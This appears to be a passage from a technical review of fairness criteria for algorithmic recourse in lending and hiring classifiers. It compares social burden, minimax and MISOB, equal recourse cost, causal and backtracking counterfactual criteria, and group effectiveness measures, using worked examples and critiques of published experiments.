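But a person who would default today may be able to become someone who would repay, and recourse is a large part of how that happens. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument that people need to be able to recover from setbacks in order to plan their lives applies to such people too, and fair opportunity extends to all individuals, including them. Social burden is therefore an incomplete measure of fair opportunity, though it is a good measure of the harm that a lender's errors do. Milli and colleagues mention that social burden could be defined over everybody instead, and say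 that most of their results would still hold.

### Smaller gaps or lower burdens

As with average recourse costs, a lender with burdens of 0.4 and 1.0 could close the gap without helping anyone. If it lowered the first group's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.5, that group's burden would rise to 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, matching the second group's. The lender would then reject 300 more of every 1,000 qualified people in the first group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and argues that the standard ways of enforcing group fairness do it routinely, because they equalise a chosen quantity while preserving as much accuracy as possible.

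*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) studies the main alternative, which is to minimize the largest group error. Its example is predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so raising the error rate for one group of them cannot be justified as redistribution from rich to poor.

The argument for preferring minimax to equality applies to burdens as well as errors. Suppose some classifier gives every group the same burden, $b$. A minimax classifier chosen from the same set minimizes the largest group burden, so that burden is at most $b$. No group therefore bears a larger burden than it would under equality.

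Minimax only makes sense alongside some requirement of accuracy. Diana and colleagues note that a classifier can reach a false negative rate of zero in every group by accepting everyone. Doing so would also bring social burden to zero, but it would put the bank out of business. Minimax also doesn't settle which classifier to choose when there are more than two groups, because many classifiers may share the same worst burden and treat the remaining groups very differently. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) deals with this by minimising the highest group error first, then the second highest among the classifiers that remain, and so on.

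A deeper worry is that group measures average over individuals. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that work on minimax fairness rarely explains why a principle about the worst off should apply to groups, and that enforcing fairness between groups can still leave the worst-off individuals with less. Suppose four wrongly rejected people in the worst group face recourse costs of 1, 1, 1 and 9. A new classifier accepts the first three and raises the last person's cost to 11. The group's total cost falls from 12 to 11, which counts as progress even though the worst-off person is now worse off.

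### Training a classifier to reduce burden

Barrainkua and colleagues built a training method called MISOB, short for "minimax social burden". It starts by training an ordinary classifier until it is reasonably accurate, then repeats three steps:

1. Run a counterfactual generator and record the recourse cost $b_i$ of each qualified person whom the classifier currently rejects. Everyone else gets zero.
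2. Give each person the weight $w_i = 1 + \alpha N b_i / \sum_j b_j$, where $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ sets how much burden matters. If nobody has any burden, all weights are 1.
3. Train the classifier again, multiplying each person's prediction error by their weight.

If $\alpha = 0.3$ and the classifier has wrongly rejected two out of ten people, at costs of 2 and 6, their weights are 1 + 3 × 2/8 = 1.75 and 1 + 3 × 6/8 = 3.25. The other eight keep a weight of 1. The next round of training therefore puts the most weight on correcting the rejection with a cost of 6.

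The method bases its weights on individuals' burdens and never uses race or gender, so despite its name, it does not identify the worst-off group. This is convenient where the law restricts the use of such data, and it lets an auditor check any grouping afterwards, including combinations of race and gender. However, the method does not guarantee an improvement for the worst-off group, so any improvement has to be measured afterwards.

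The main experiment uses Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. "Qualified" means earning that much, which is only a stand-in for deserving a loan. Barrainkua and colleagues trained a small neural network on ten random splits of the data and compared MISOB with Hardt's post-processing method, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions to equalise true positive rates. The results below use Growing Spheres, which generates counterfactuals by sampling random points at increasing distances from a person until the classifier accepts one.

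| Groups | Correction | Worst burden | Gap in burden | Lowest true positive rate | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 4.56 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Race | Post-processing | 4.96 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Race | MISOB | 3.01 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Gender | None | 4.73 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gender | Post-processing | 24.46 | 13.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gender | MISOB | 2.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

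For race, MISOB cut the highest group burden from 4.56 to 3.01 and the lowest from 4.53 to 2.16. Every group was better off, but some gained more than others, so the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.85. It is hard to see why anyone would choose the original classifier, though it would be the fairer one judged by the gap alone. Accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.82, although values of $\alpha$ above 0.5 could lower it.

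MISOB's gain seems to have come mostly from correcting the lender's mistaken rejections of qualified people, rather than from making recourse easier. In the group with the lowest true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejected fell by about a third, from 73% to 48%, and the worst burden fell by about the same proportion. If the same group was worst on both measures, the average recourse cost for those still wrongly rejected hardly changed.

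The figures for everyone, including people whom the classifier correctly rejected, support this reading. The highest expected cost fell from about 116 to 93, but the gap between racial groups fell only from 28.4 to 27.4. Someone who thinks a lender owes correctly rejected people an equal chance would find that most of the original inequality remains.

### When equal true positive rates make recourse harder

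Barrainkua and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that enforcing equal true positive rates can substantially increase the burden on qualified people. The Adult results only weakly support this. In six of the nine comparisons, which covered three groupings (race, gender, and the two combined) under three generators, the post-processed classifier had a true positive rate of 0.00 in every group. It met Hardt's criterion by accepting practically no qualified people, so these runs show only that rejecting nearly all qualified people burdens them.

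The three comparisons by race are little better. Their lowest true positive rate averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.51, and a rate between 0 and 1 can only vary that much if most of its values are near 0 or 1.

Hardt's method can still leave some people without useful recourse. When it uses only a classifier's yes-or-no decisions, it equalises rates by reversing some of them at random, with probabilities that depend on the group. It can help the group with the lower rate by accepting some of its rejected members, but it cannot distinguish the qualified ones, so if most are not qualified, this produces many bad loans. Turning down some accepted members of the other group is then cheaper for the lender. Those people's features already satisfy the original classifier, so changing them would not help.

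This appears to happen in results from the extended version of *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025). On the German credit data, post-processing again came close to rejecting everyone, and the neural network's lowest true positive rate fell from 0.75 to 0.05. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about financial distress, the classifier still worked to some extent. The gap in true positive rates between people over 30 and younger people fell from 0.33 to 0.01. But the lower rate also fell, from 0.30 to 0.25, so the higher one must have fallen from 0.63 to about 0.26. With Growing Spheres, the worst group's burden rose from 3.27 to 5.32.

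That is levelling down, and in this case equal true positive rates did come with heavier burdens. The example is a weak estimate, because the post-processed burden had a standard deviation of 3.08 and the classifier was right only 53% of the time on data split evenly between the two outcomes. In the same example, MISOB had a lower worst burden, 1.65, but slightly widened the gap in true positive rates, from 0.33 to 0.37.

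### Do other corrections carry over to recourse?

Cavus and Yardimci, in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested several other corrections on a wider range of data. They used five datasets (four about credit, and Adult), three types of model (logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting) and three counterfactual generators. They took up to 50 rejected people per group from each test set, and the generators produced 3,357 counterfactuals, all of which the models accepted. These cover far fewer people, because the same person can receive a counterfactual from each generator. The German Credit sample had only 14 rejected people from the disadvantaged group and 22 from the other, so one unusual applicant could shift its averages.

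The comparison between groups covered proximity, the number of features changed, and how far past the threshold each counterfactual landed. The gap on each measure is the disadvantaged group's average minus the advantaged group's, or zero if the disadvantaged group's average is lower.

All three corrections alter the training data before the model learns from it. Reweighting gives some examples more influence to balance outcomes between groups. Uniform resampling repeats examples from under-represented groups. Preferential resampling repeats or drops examples near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain.

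Reweighting often made decisions fairer. For logistic regression on Taiwanese credit-card data, it raised women's true positive rate from 73% to 91% of men's. But across the whole study, the average gap in proximity grew from 0.0076 with no correction to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. The gap differed significantly across the strategies (p = 0.0016).

These amounts are small. The distance measure runs from 0 to 1 and averages the changes across all features, so in a dataset with 20 features, the extra 0.0045 under reweighting is like moving one feature by 9% of its range. The result shows that fairer decisions need not bring fairer recourse, but not that they usually make recourse much worse.

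Cavus and Yardimci recommend preferential resampling as the correction that best serves both aims, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Preferential resampling cut the average gap in how far counterfactuals landed past the threshold from 0.200 to 0.093, though the differences between strategies on that measure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

The correction also overshot on Adult. Before it, qualified women's acceptance rate was 91% to 93% of qualified men's, depending on the model. Afterwards it was 1.6 to 1.8 times the men's rate, far outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Cavus and Yardimci treat as acceptable. Their measure of the recourse gap counts any disadvantage to men as zero, so it could not show an overcorrection in recourse.

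The one-sided measure also depends on labelling the groups correctly. In a dataset of home-equity loans, the study treats people with less than 15 years of credit history as disadvantaged, a group that would include Maya. But the uncorrected logistic regression gave them a true positive rate 1.33 times that of people with longer histories. Reweighting lowered the ratio to 1.00, which removed an advantage from the group it was supposed to help.

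The choice of generator mattered more clearly than the type of model. The generators differed significantly in proximity (p = 0.014), while the three types of model narrowly did not (p = 0.058). The What-If method, which gives a rejected person the nearest accepted person in the data as a target, produced the largest gaps. NICE also starts from a real accepted person but copies as few of that person's features as possible. MOC, an evolutionary method, searches freely for changes that do well on several criteria at once, and its gaps in proximity and in the number of features changed were close to zero on all five datasets.

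Cavus and Yardimci's explanation is that a method tied to real examples serves groups with few accepted members poorly, because their nearest example may be far away. If so, part of a measured gap in recourse comes from the search and would remain even with a fair classifier. In Barrainkua's results for the same uncorrected Adult classifier, the worst racial group's burden was 1.28, 4.56 or 6.25, depending on which of three generators produced the advice. A lender could therefore report a much lighter burden by switching generators, without changing any decisions.

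## Equal cost of recourse

One way to make recourse fair is to require that it cost every group the same on average. Gupta and colleagues proposed the first criterion of this kind for classifiers. They measure a rejected person's recourse cost, $r$, as the distance to the nearest counterfactual. A classifier is fair if the average distance is the same, or nearly the same, for the rejected members of each group:

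$$\left|\,\bar r(G_1^-) - \bar r(G_2^-)\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $G_1^-$ and $G_2^-$ are the rejected members of the two groups, a bar means an average, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. The designer looks for the most accurate classifier that meets the condition.

Gupta and colleagues took their definition of recourse from Ustun and colleagues but left out the feasible set, because they wanted to compare groups rather than advise anyone. Their criterion therefore counts changes that nobody can make, such as the three extra years of credit history in Maya's nearest counterfactual.

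Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) still use the measure in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, where they apply it to 39 datasets and take the largest gap between any two groups. They also describe a variant that compares only the extra cost people bear when a method requires plausible or sparse changes.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that equalising recourse across groups requires moving the classifier's decision boundary. They considered and rejected the option of changing only the lender's advice. A program could search for sets of actions whose costs match across groups, but each person's lowest-cost route to acceptance would stay the same. To make the costs match, the lender would have to steer people in the better-placed group towards higher-cost actions than they need, and those people could ignore the advice and take the lowest-cost route.

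### Training for equal distance

Gupta and colleagues worked mainly with support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate accepted from rejected people with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on each side. In the simplest kind, the boundary is straight and a person's score is $w \cdot x + b$, with acceptance above zero. A rejected person's distance to the boundary is their shortfall divided by the length of $w$. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average feature values of the rejected members of the two groups, the gap between the group averages is

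$$u = \frac{|\,w \cdot (m_1 - m_2)\,|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The constant $b$ cancels out, so with a straight boundary the criterion holds exactly when the rejected members of both groups have the same average score. If the newcomers Maya's bank rejects average 45 points and the lifelong residents it rejects average 52, the bank fails the criterion.

The training method adds a penalty for the gap to the SVM's usual objective, with a setting $\lambda$ for how much the gap matters. The difficulty is that the gap depends on who is rejected, which nobody knows until the classifier exists. Gupta and colleagues get round this by repetition:

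1. Train an ordinary SVM and note whom it rejects.
2. Train it again, penalising the gap between those people's average distances.
3. Note whom the new classifier rejects and repeat until the list stops changing.

Tests of the method used four datasets. Women were the disadvantaged group in German credit data and in records of criminal reoffending. The comparison was between married people and everyone else in Taiwanese credit data, and between people under 35 and older people in Give Me Some Credit. The table gives the average reduction in the gap for SVMs with straight boundaries and SVMs with curved (polynomial) ones.

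| Dataset | Straight, training data | Straight, new data | Curved, training data | Curved, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Taiwanese credit | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| Reoffending | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. But the straight-boundary method achieved little on new data, and only those results matter to future applicants. Small samples probably explain much of the shortfall. The reoffending data had 402 features and only 800 people in the training set, so there were many ways to match the groups' averages for the rejected people in that set without matching them for anyone else. The test set had 200 people, only some of them rejected, so its averages were noisy too.

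For classifiers whose formula is unavailable, Gupta and colleagues estimate each person's distance from the boundary by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's nearby decisions. They then retrain the classifier with less weight on rejected people who are farther away. For example, people at distances of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Training then penalises the classifier less for accepting the distant people, so the boundary moves towards them. On new data, this cut the gap by 14% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the type of model, and reduced accuracy by up to about 7%.

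The weighting applies to everyone the classifier rejects, including people who would have repaid. As a side effect, a lower weight for these people makes training less likely to correct their mistaken rejection. MISOB, the method of Barrainkua and colleagues, instead gives the most weight to qualified people with the highest recourse costs.

### When one change brings others

Distance measures assume that a person can change each feature by itself. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the problem with this assumption using an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Her total is $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, so she is $25,000 short. If she changes only one feature, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

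But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects her savings. An equation like this for each feature makes up a structural causal model, and it allows a lender to work out the effect of a raise in three steps. First, find her $U$ from what she has now: 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Next, set her salary to a new figure, say $85,000. Finally, recalculate her savings with the same $U$: 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and she gets the loan. A raise of $10,000 is enough, where the counterfactual explanation asked for $25,000.

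A plan can also fail because changing one feature changes others. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The air there is colder, by about one degree for every 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is in general guaranteed to work only if the changed features don't affect any others.

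The error can hide a difference between groups. Imagine a second applicant, from another group, with the same salary and the same balance. He supports his parents and can save only 10% of any raise. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her total but only $1.50 to his, so he needs a raise of about $16,700. Suppose the lender measures cost as the percentage change in whatever the person acts on. By distance, the cheapest route for both of them is to increase their balance by 20%. Once the effect on savings counts, she can do it with a 13% raise. He would need a 22% raise, so he does better to add 20% to his balance. The lender would report equal costs when his is half as high again as hers. (The calculation treats the extra savings as free and immediate, which flatters her position a little.)

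### Equal causal cost for groups and for individuals

von Kügelgen and colleagues rewrote Gupta's criterion with these effects included. Let $r_c(v)$ be the lowest cost of an action that gets person $v$ accepted after all its side effects. At the group level, unfairness is the largest difference between two groups' averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{group}} = \max_{a,\,a'} \left|\,\bar r_c(G_a^-) - \bar r_c(G_{a'}^-)\,\right|$$

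They also proposed a stricter criterion for individuals. Each person has a "counterfactual twin" in every other group, with the same hidden variables but with every feature that group membership affects recalculated. If $v_a$ is the twin of $v$ in group $a$, then

$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{v,\,a} \left|\,r_c(v) - r_c(v_a)\,\right|$$

Recourse is individually fair only if no one's cost of recourse would have been different had they belonged to another group. The measure of unfairness is the largest such difference for any person, and it must be zero, so a single person can make a classifier fail.

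Equal group averages do not guarantee individual fairness. In the paper's counterexample, a person's group and a hidden trait are each decided by a fair coin toss. The classifier uses one feature, which equals the trait in one group and its opposite in the other. A hypothetical entrance exam works the same way. Half the applicants in each group are at their best in the morning and half in the evening, and they pass only if they take the exam at their best time. One group takes it in the morning and the other in the evening. Half of each group fails, all by the same amount, so the distance criterion and the causal group criterion are both satisfied. Yet every person who failed would have passed in the other group. The unfair treatment of morning people in one group and evening people in the other cancels out in the averages.

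A classifier guarantees individual fairness if it uses only features that group membership does not affect, directly or through other features, and if a person and their twin have the same actions available at the same cost. The first condition means that the two have the same values for every feature the classifier uses, so any action that works for one works for the other.

Both assumptions can easily fail. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention groups that are barred by law from certain jobs or discouraged from applying for a certificate. The assumption about cost would also fail for Maya and Tom if newcomers generally lack nearby parents who can pay off a card. In that case, a bank could remove every feature that being a newcomer affects and still leave newcomers with the harder task.

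The guarantee also limits which features a classifier can use. Sex, age and ethnicity affect so much of a person's life that few features may be left. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest keeping the part of each feature that does not come from group membership. In the savings example, a lender would use the $U$ of $2,500 instead of the full balance. But nobody observes $U$, and inferring it requires assumptions that no data can test.

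### The simulations

To compare these approaches, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated datasets of 500 people in two groups, with three features each, and trained several classifiers on them. They measured accuracy on 3,000 further people and recourse on 50 rejected people from each group. In the simplest dataset, the features have no effect on one another. Two of them tend to be higher in one group, and the third is unrelated to group. All three predict the outcome equally well. These are the results for SVMs with straight boundaries:

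| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in distance | Gap in causal cost | Largest individual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM, all features | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| Gupta's method | 68.1% | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Only the feature unrelated to group | 65.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| That feature plus the true hidden variables | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

Gupta's method nearly closes the gap in distance but loses most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. According to the formula for the gap, a straight boundary can close it only by giving the average rejected member of each group the same score, which is hard to do while relying on two features that differ between the groups. The classifier probably relies mainly on the third feature instead, which would explain why its accuracy is close to that of the classifier that uses only that feature.

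Part of the loss comes from the straight boundary. When von Kügelgen and colleagues let cross-validation choose the boundary's shape, Gupta's method kept an accuracy of 86.4% on the same data and reduced the gap in distance to 0.01. Letting the shape vary did not help on data whose features affect one another linearly, where accuracy fell to 60.5%. The gap in distance disappeared, but a lender that checked only distances would have missed a remaining gap of 0.33 in causal cost, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary SVM.

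The last row of the table appears to combine high accuracy with equal recourse costs, but its classifier uses the true hidden variables, which the researchers knew only because they had generated the data. They describe its accuracy as an upper bound on what a real lender could achieve. Even as an upper bound, the figure is hard to reconcile with their published equations. Group membership shifts two of the features and, through them, the chance of a favourable outcome, so a classifier without that information should be less accurate. Calculating from the equations gives a maximum accuracy of about 78%, although the same calculation reproduces the reported figures for the ordinary SVM and for the single feature.

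The group gaps in that row are puzzling too. If a classifier's inputs are independent of group, it should reject similar people in both groups, and the averages should differ only by chance. Yet the gap in distance is 0.96, the same as the ordinary SVM's. Both results would make sense if group still had some influence on the inputs. Until someone resolves this, the simulation is weak evidence that using hidden variables can achieve individual fairness without reducing accuracy.

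The causal criteria also depend on having the right causal model. In a dataset with curved relationships between features, the ordinary SVM's true gap in causal cost was 0.12. Estimating the relationships as straight lines gave a gap of 0.30, and a more flexible estimate gave 0.27. Across the simulations, estimated models sometimes overstated and sometimes understated unfairness, with no clear pattern. Lenders have no true model to check against, which is one reason studies such as *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* still compare distances.

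### Recourse in the census data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also applied their criteria to Adult, the US census dataset. They took the causal graph from earlier work and fitted neural networks to estimate each relationship. The classifier did not use sex, age or nationality, and predicted high earnings with 78.4% accuracy. They defined eight groups by sex, whether a person was 38 or older, and whether the person was a US national. They drew 10 rejected people from each group, 80 in all, and constructed seven twins for each person, one in each of the other groups.

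The largest gap between two groups' average causal costs was 33.32. A person's cost differed from their twins' by 24.32 on average and by 61.53 at most. The largest difference belonged to an older woman, not a US national, who worked 25 hours a week. Here she is with three of her twins, all of them in the older age group:

| Person | Weekly hours | Cheapest action found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
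| Non-US woman (the real person) | 25 | Work 92 hours a week | 67.0 |
| Non-US man | 30.3 | Become self-employed and work 92 hours | 61.7 |
| US woman | 28.8 | Get a professional degree, work in the private sector | 6.4 |
| US man | 36.2 | Get a professional degree, work in the private sector | 5.5 |

The table shows that nationality can change the recommended action completely, even when the classifier never sees it. But the sizes of the gaps mean very little. Each extra hour a week adds one to the cost, so the real woman's cost of going from 25 to 92 hours is 67. Years of professional training, such as qualifying as a lawyer, cost only about 6, less than working seven more hours a week. Weighting hours and education differently would produce a very different gap and might also change the advice, which should not tell anyone to work 92 hours a week in any case.

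With 10 people per group, one unusual person can change a group's average a lot. The more reliable finding is that the choice between distance and causal cost can change which groups are furthest apart. The widest gap was between older non-US women and older US men by distance, but between older non-US women and older US women by causal cost.

### Had this person been of another group

It is harder to say in what sense the woman's US twin is still the same person. The twin has a different job, hours and education, because the model assumes that nationality affects all three. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) object to imagining people with a different race or other protected trait at all, and give two reasons.

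First, it is often unclear what the imagined change would be. Changing someone's race could mean changing their skin colour, their ancestry, how other people see them or which box they tick on a form, and each would have different effects. Second, social categories are closely tied to other features. In US census data, birthplace, ethnicity, racial category and socioeconomic status are often used to define one another. A structural causal model assumes that one can intervene on a single variable without changing the mechanisms that determine the others, and it is doubtful that race can be separated from other variables in this way.

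The objection undermines the individual criterion of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which compares each person with an imagined member of another group. It weakens their group criterion much less, because that criterion compares real members of each group and uses the causal model only to predict what happens when people change their salary or savings.

Bynum and colleagues propose asking instead what would explain a different outcome for a person, given who that person is. They use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep every equation in the causal model unchanged and vary the starting conditions. In the savings example, an ordinary counterfactual sets the applicant's salary to $85,000 and works forwards. A backtracking one starts from her getting the loan and works backwards to circumstances that could have led to it, such as a better-paid first job or a higher $U$. Her protected traits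 stay fixed throughout. The analyst has to choose which alternative circumstances to consider and how to weight them. In the simplest version, the analyst draws new values from the whole population for everything a person could change.

The next step is to choose an "opportunity set" $S$, the changeable features that represent opportunity in the case at hand, such as job qualifications. A classifier satisfies group-level equality of counterfactual opportunity if, for every outcome $y^*$ and every pair of groups $g$ and $g'$,

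$$P(S^* \mid \hat Y^* = y^*, G = g) = P(S^* \mid \hat Y^* = y^*, G = g')$$

The stars mark values in the imagined alternatives. Under this definition, the qualifications with which people could have got a given outcome should have the same distribution in every group. Applying the definition to recourse means restricting both sides to people who were actually rejected.

Their example is a firm that offers a job to anyone who belongs to the majority group or has qualifications above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and qualifications follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Members of the majority get the job in every alternative, so their average qualification when hired is 0. Members of the minority get it only in the alternatives where they are above the threshold, so their average when hired is 0.8. The distributions differ, so the firm doesn't meet the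 definition, and showing this doesn't require imagining a minority applicant as a member of the majority. However, the recourse version of the definition can't be applied here, because the firm never rejects anyone from the majority.

A more serious weakness is that the definition doesn't take into account how often people in each group succeed. Suppose two groups have identical qualifications, and a firm hires 90% of one group and 10% of the other at random. The people it hires have the same spread of qualifications in both groups, and so do the people it turns away. The firm satisfies the definition, although one group has nine times the other's chance of a job.

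Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring in two settings, one where qualifications were balanced between age groups and one where age-related circumstances had affected one group's qualifications. They tested an individual version of the criterion, which compares each person's possible qualifications with those of others. In the balanced setting, any model that used only changeable features passed. In the unbalanced setting, every model failed. They note that even a random classifier would fail there, because it would leave the imbalance in place. They conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever caused the imbalance, a remedy von Kügelgen and colleagues also discuss.

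It is odd to hold a classifier responsible for this imbalance. Bynum and colleagues let the analyst leave the unbalanced qualification out of the opportunity set $S$ if the imbalance is morally acceptable, and a suitable model will then pass. The choice of $S$ also decided the result on data about US law students. A random classifier and a conventional counterfactually fair one both passed when $S$ contained only the hidden parts of students' grades and exam scores, but no classifier passed once the actual entrance-exam score was added. The analyst therefore makes much of the moral judgement when choosing $S$, before calculating anything.

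### Comparing similar people

Comparing real people is a simpler way to avoid imaginary twins. In *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler start from one individual and find the most similar people in each group. They calculate the causal recourse cost for each rejected person among these, then divide one group's average by the other's. A ratio of 1 means equal effort. Expanding the selection to the whole dataset gives a comparison between whole groups.

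Raimondi and colleagues think their criterion works better than that of von Kügelgen and colleagues when a rejected person's twin would have been accepted. The twin's recourse cost is then zero, so comparing the two mostly reflects an unfair decision. Their criterion still compares effort in this case because it uses similar people in the other group whom the classifier also rejected.

On German credit data, with sex as the protected trait, rejected people in the disadvantaged group faced costs about three times as high as those of similar people in the other group. Across the whole dataset, the ratio was only about 1.3. Individual unfairness can therefore be much worse than a comparison of group averages suggests, though the estimates for small circles of similar people rest on few people and vary a good deal. The actions considered were also strange, since people could change only the size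 of the loan and their age, which could only increase.

Matching people by their present features can miss the effects of past discrimination. If discrimination has lowered a woman's salary, the method compares her with men who earn the same low salary. Von Kügelgen's criterion counts this disadvantage because it compares her with a twin who would have had a higher salary. Rejecting the twin for the reasons Bynum and colleagues describe therefore also means losing a way to count such disadvantages.

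Raimondi and colleagues add a second measure, the share of people in each group who have any recourse at all. Their experiments set few limits on what people could do, so everyone had recourse and the measure made no difference. With realistic limits it would matter, because an average cost can include only people who have an effective action. If three people in a group face costs of 2, 4 and 12, the average is 6. If the third person loses their only effective action, the average falls to 3.

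## Equal success rates and equal choice of actions

An audit can compare groups mainly by how many of their members can obtain recourse, instead of by its average cost. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, built FACTS, an auditing framework that does this. It tries many actions on many small groups of rejected people and compares how often the actions work for, say, the men and the women in each group. Ezzeddine and colleagues later used two of its measures, equal effectiveness and equal choice for recourse, to evaluate the counterfactuals they generate.

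### When the average and the success rate disagree

Kavouras and colleagues imagine a company whose classifier chooses employees for promotion by how efficiently they finish projects and how much their contracts are worth. The classifier has rejected five employees from each of two racial groups. Suppose their recourse costs are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 in group A and 1, 1, 1, 2 and 6 in group B. The averages are 2.0 and 2.2, so the classifier is unfair to group B when fairness is measured by mean recourse cost.

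Now suppose nobody can manage an action costing more than 2 before the next round of promotions. Three of the five people in group A can still obtain recourse, compared with four of the five in group B, so group A is worse off by this measure. Group B's average cost is higher only because one employee's cost is 6. If hers were 4, the group's average would be 1.8.

The share of a group that can obtain recourse within each budget forms a curve, which Kavouras and colleagues call the effectiveness-cost distribution. In group A, 40% can obtain recourse with a budget of 1, 60% with 2 and 100% with 3. In group B, the share is 60%, 80% and 80% at the same budgets, and reaches 100% only at a budget of 6. The curves cross, so which group has the higher share depends on the budget.

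| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean recourse | Average cost | 2.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Equal effectiveness | Share who can obtain recourse at any cost | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | Share who can do so for 2 or less | 60% | 80% | A |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | Share who can do so for 3 or less | 100% | 80% | B |
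| Equal cost of effectiveness | Budget at which 60% can do so | 2 | 1 | A |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | Budget at which everyone can do so | 3 | 6 | B |

A stricter criterion, the fair effectiveness-cost trade-off, requires the two curves to match at every budget. To allow for chance, Kavouras and colleagues apply a standard statistical test to the largest gap between the curves, which here is 20 percentage points. With five people per group, the gap would have to reach about 86 points to fail the test at the usual 5% level. With 100 people per group, the limit drops to about 19 points, so the same curves would fail.

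Because picking one budget can look arbitrary, *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) measures the area under a group's curve over a range of budgets. It also counts a counterfactual only if a chain of small, feasible changes leads to it. In the promotion example, the areas between budgets of 0 and 6 are 4.0 for group A and 3.8 for group B, so group B is worse off again. The area up to the highest cost equals that cost minus the group's average cost (6 − 2.0 and 6 − 2.2), so the group with the higher average always has the smaller area. If the range stops at 3, the areas are 1.0 and 1.4, and group A is worse off. The designer still has to decide which costs are realistic when choosing the range.

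### An action for each person or one for the whole group

The effectiveness of an action for a group is the share of the group's rejected members whom the classifier would accept after they took it. Kavouras and colleagues extend this to a set of actions $A$ in two ways. In the micro view, each person picks whichever action suits them. In the macro view, somebody applies a single action to the whole group. If $a(x)$ is person $x$ after action $a$, and $G$ is the set of rejected members, then

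$$\text{micro}(A, G) = \frac{|\{x \in G : f(a(x)) \ge \tau \text{ for some } a \in A\}|}{|G|}$$

$$\text{macro}(A, G) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{|\{x \in G : f(a(x)) \ge \tau\}|}{|G|}$$

Suppose Maya's bank has rejected ten lifelong residents and ten newcomers, and considers two actions: repaying £4,000 of card debt and earning £5,000 more. Repayment would work for six residents and a raise for five. Either action would work for three of these people, so eight residents could use at least one. Among the newcomers, repayment would work for four people and a raise for four others, so eight newcomers could also use at least one.

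| Measure | Residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-effectiveness | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-effectiveness | 60% | 40% |
| Actions that work for at least 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Actions that work for at least 40% | 2 | 2 |

The bank achieves equal effectiveness in the micro view and fails it in the macro view. The last two rows illustrate equal choice for recourse, which requires each group to have the same number of actions that work for at least a share $\varphi$ of its rejected members:

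$$|\{a \in A : \text{eff}(a, G_0) \ge \varphi\}| = |\{a \in A : \text{eff}(a, G_1) \ge \varphi\}|$$

The bank passes if $\varphi$ is 40% and fails if it is 50%.

The macro view makes most sense when an organisation or government carries out the action and pays for it. In one part of the promotion example, employees of both races face identical recourse costs, but those in group A need more valuable contracts and those in group B need to work more efficiently. An efficiency training programme would get two-thirds of group B's members promoted and none of group A's, a difference that comparing individual costs would not reveal.

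The micro view is the relevant one for an applicant choosing her own action, because it makes no difference to Maya whether an action that works for her also works for half of all newcomers. Equal choice has only a macro form, so despite its name it doesn't count the options open to each person. In the example, the average resident has 1.1 actions that work and the average newcomer has 0.8, whatever the value of $\varphi$.

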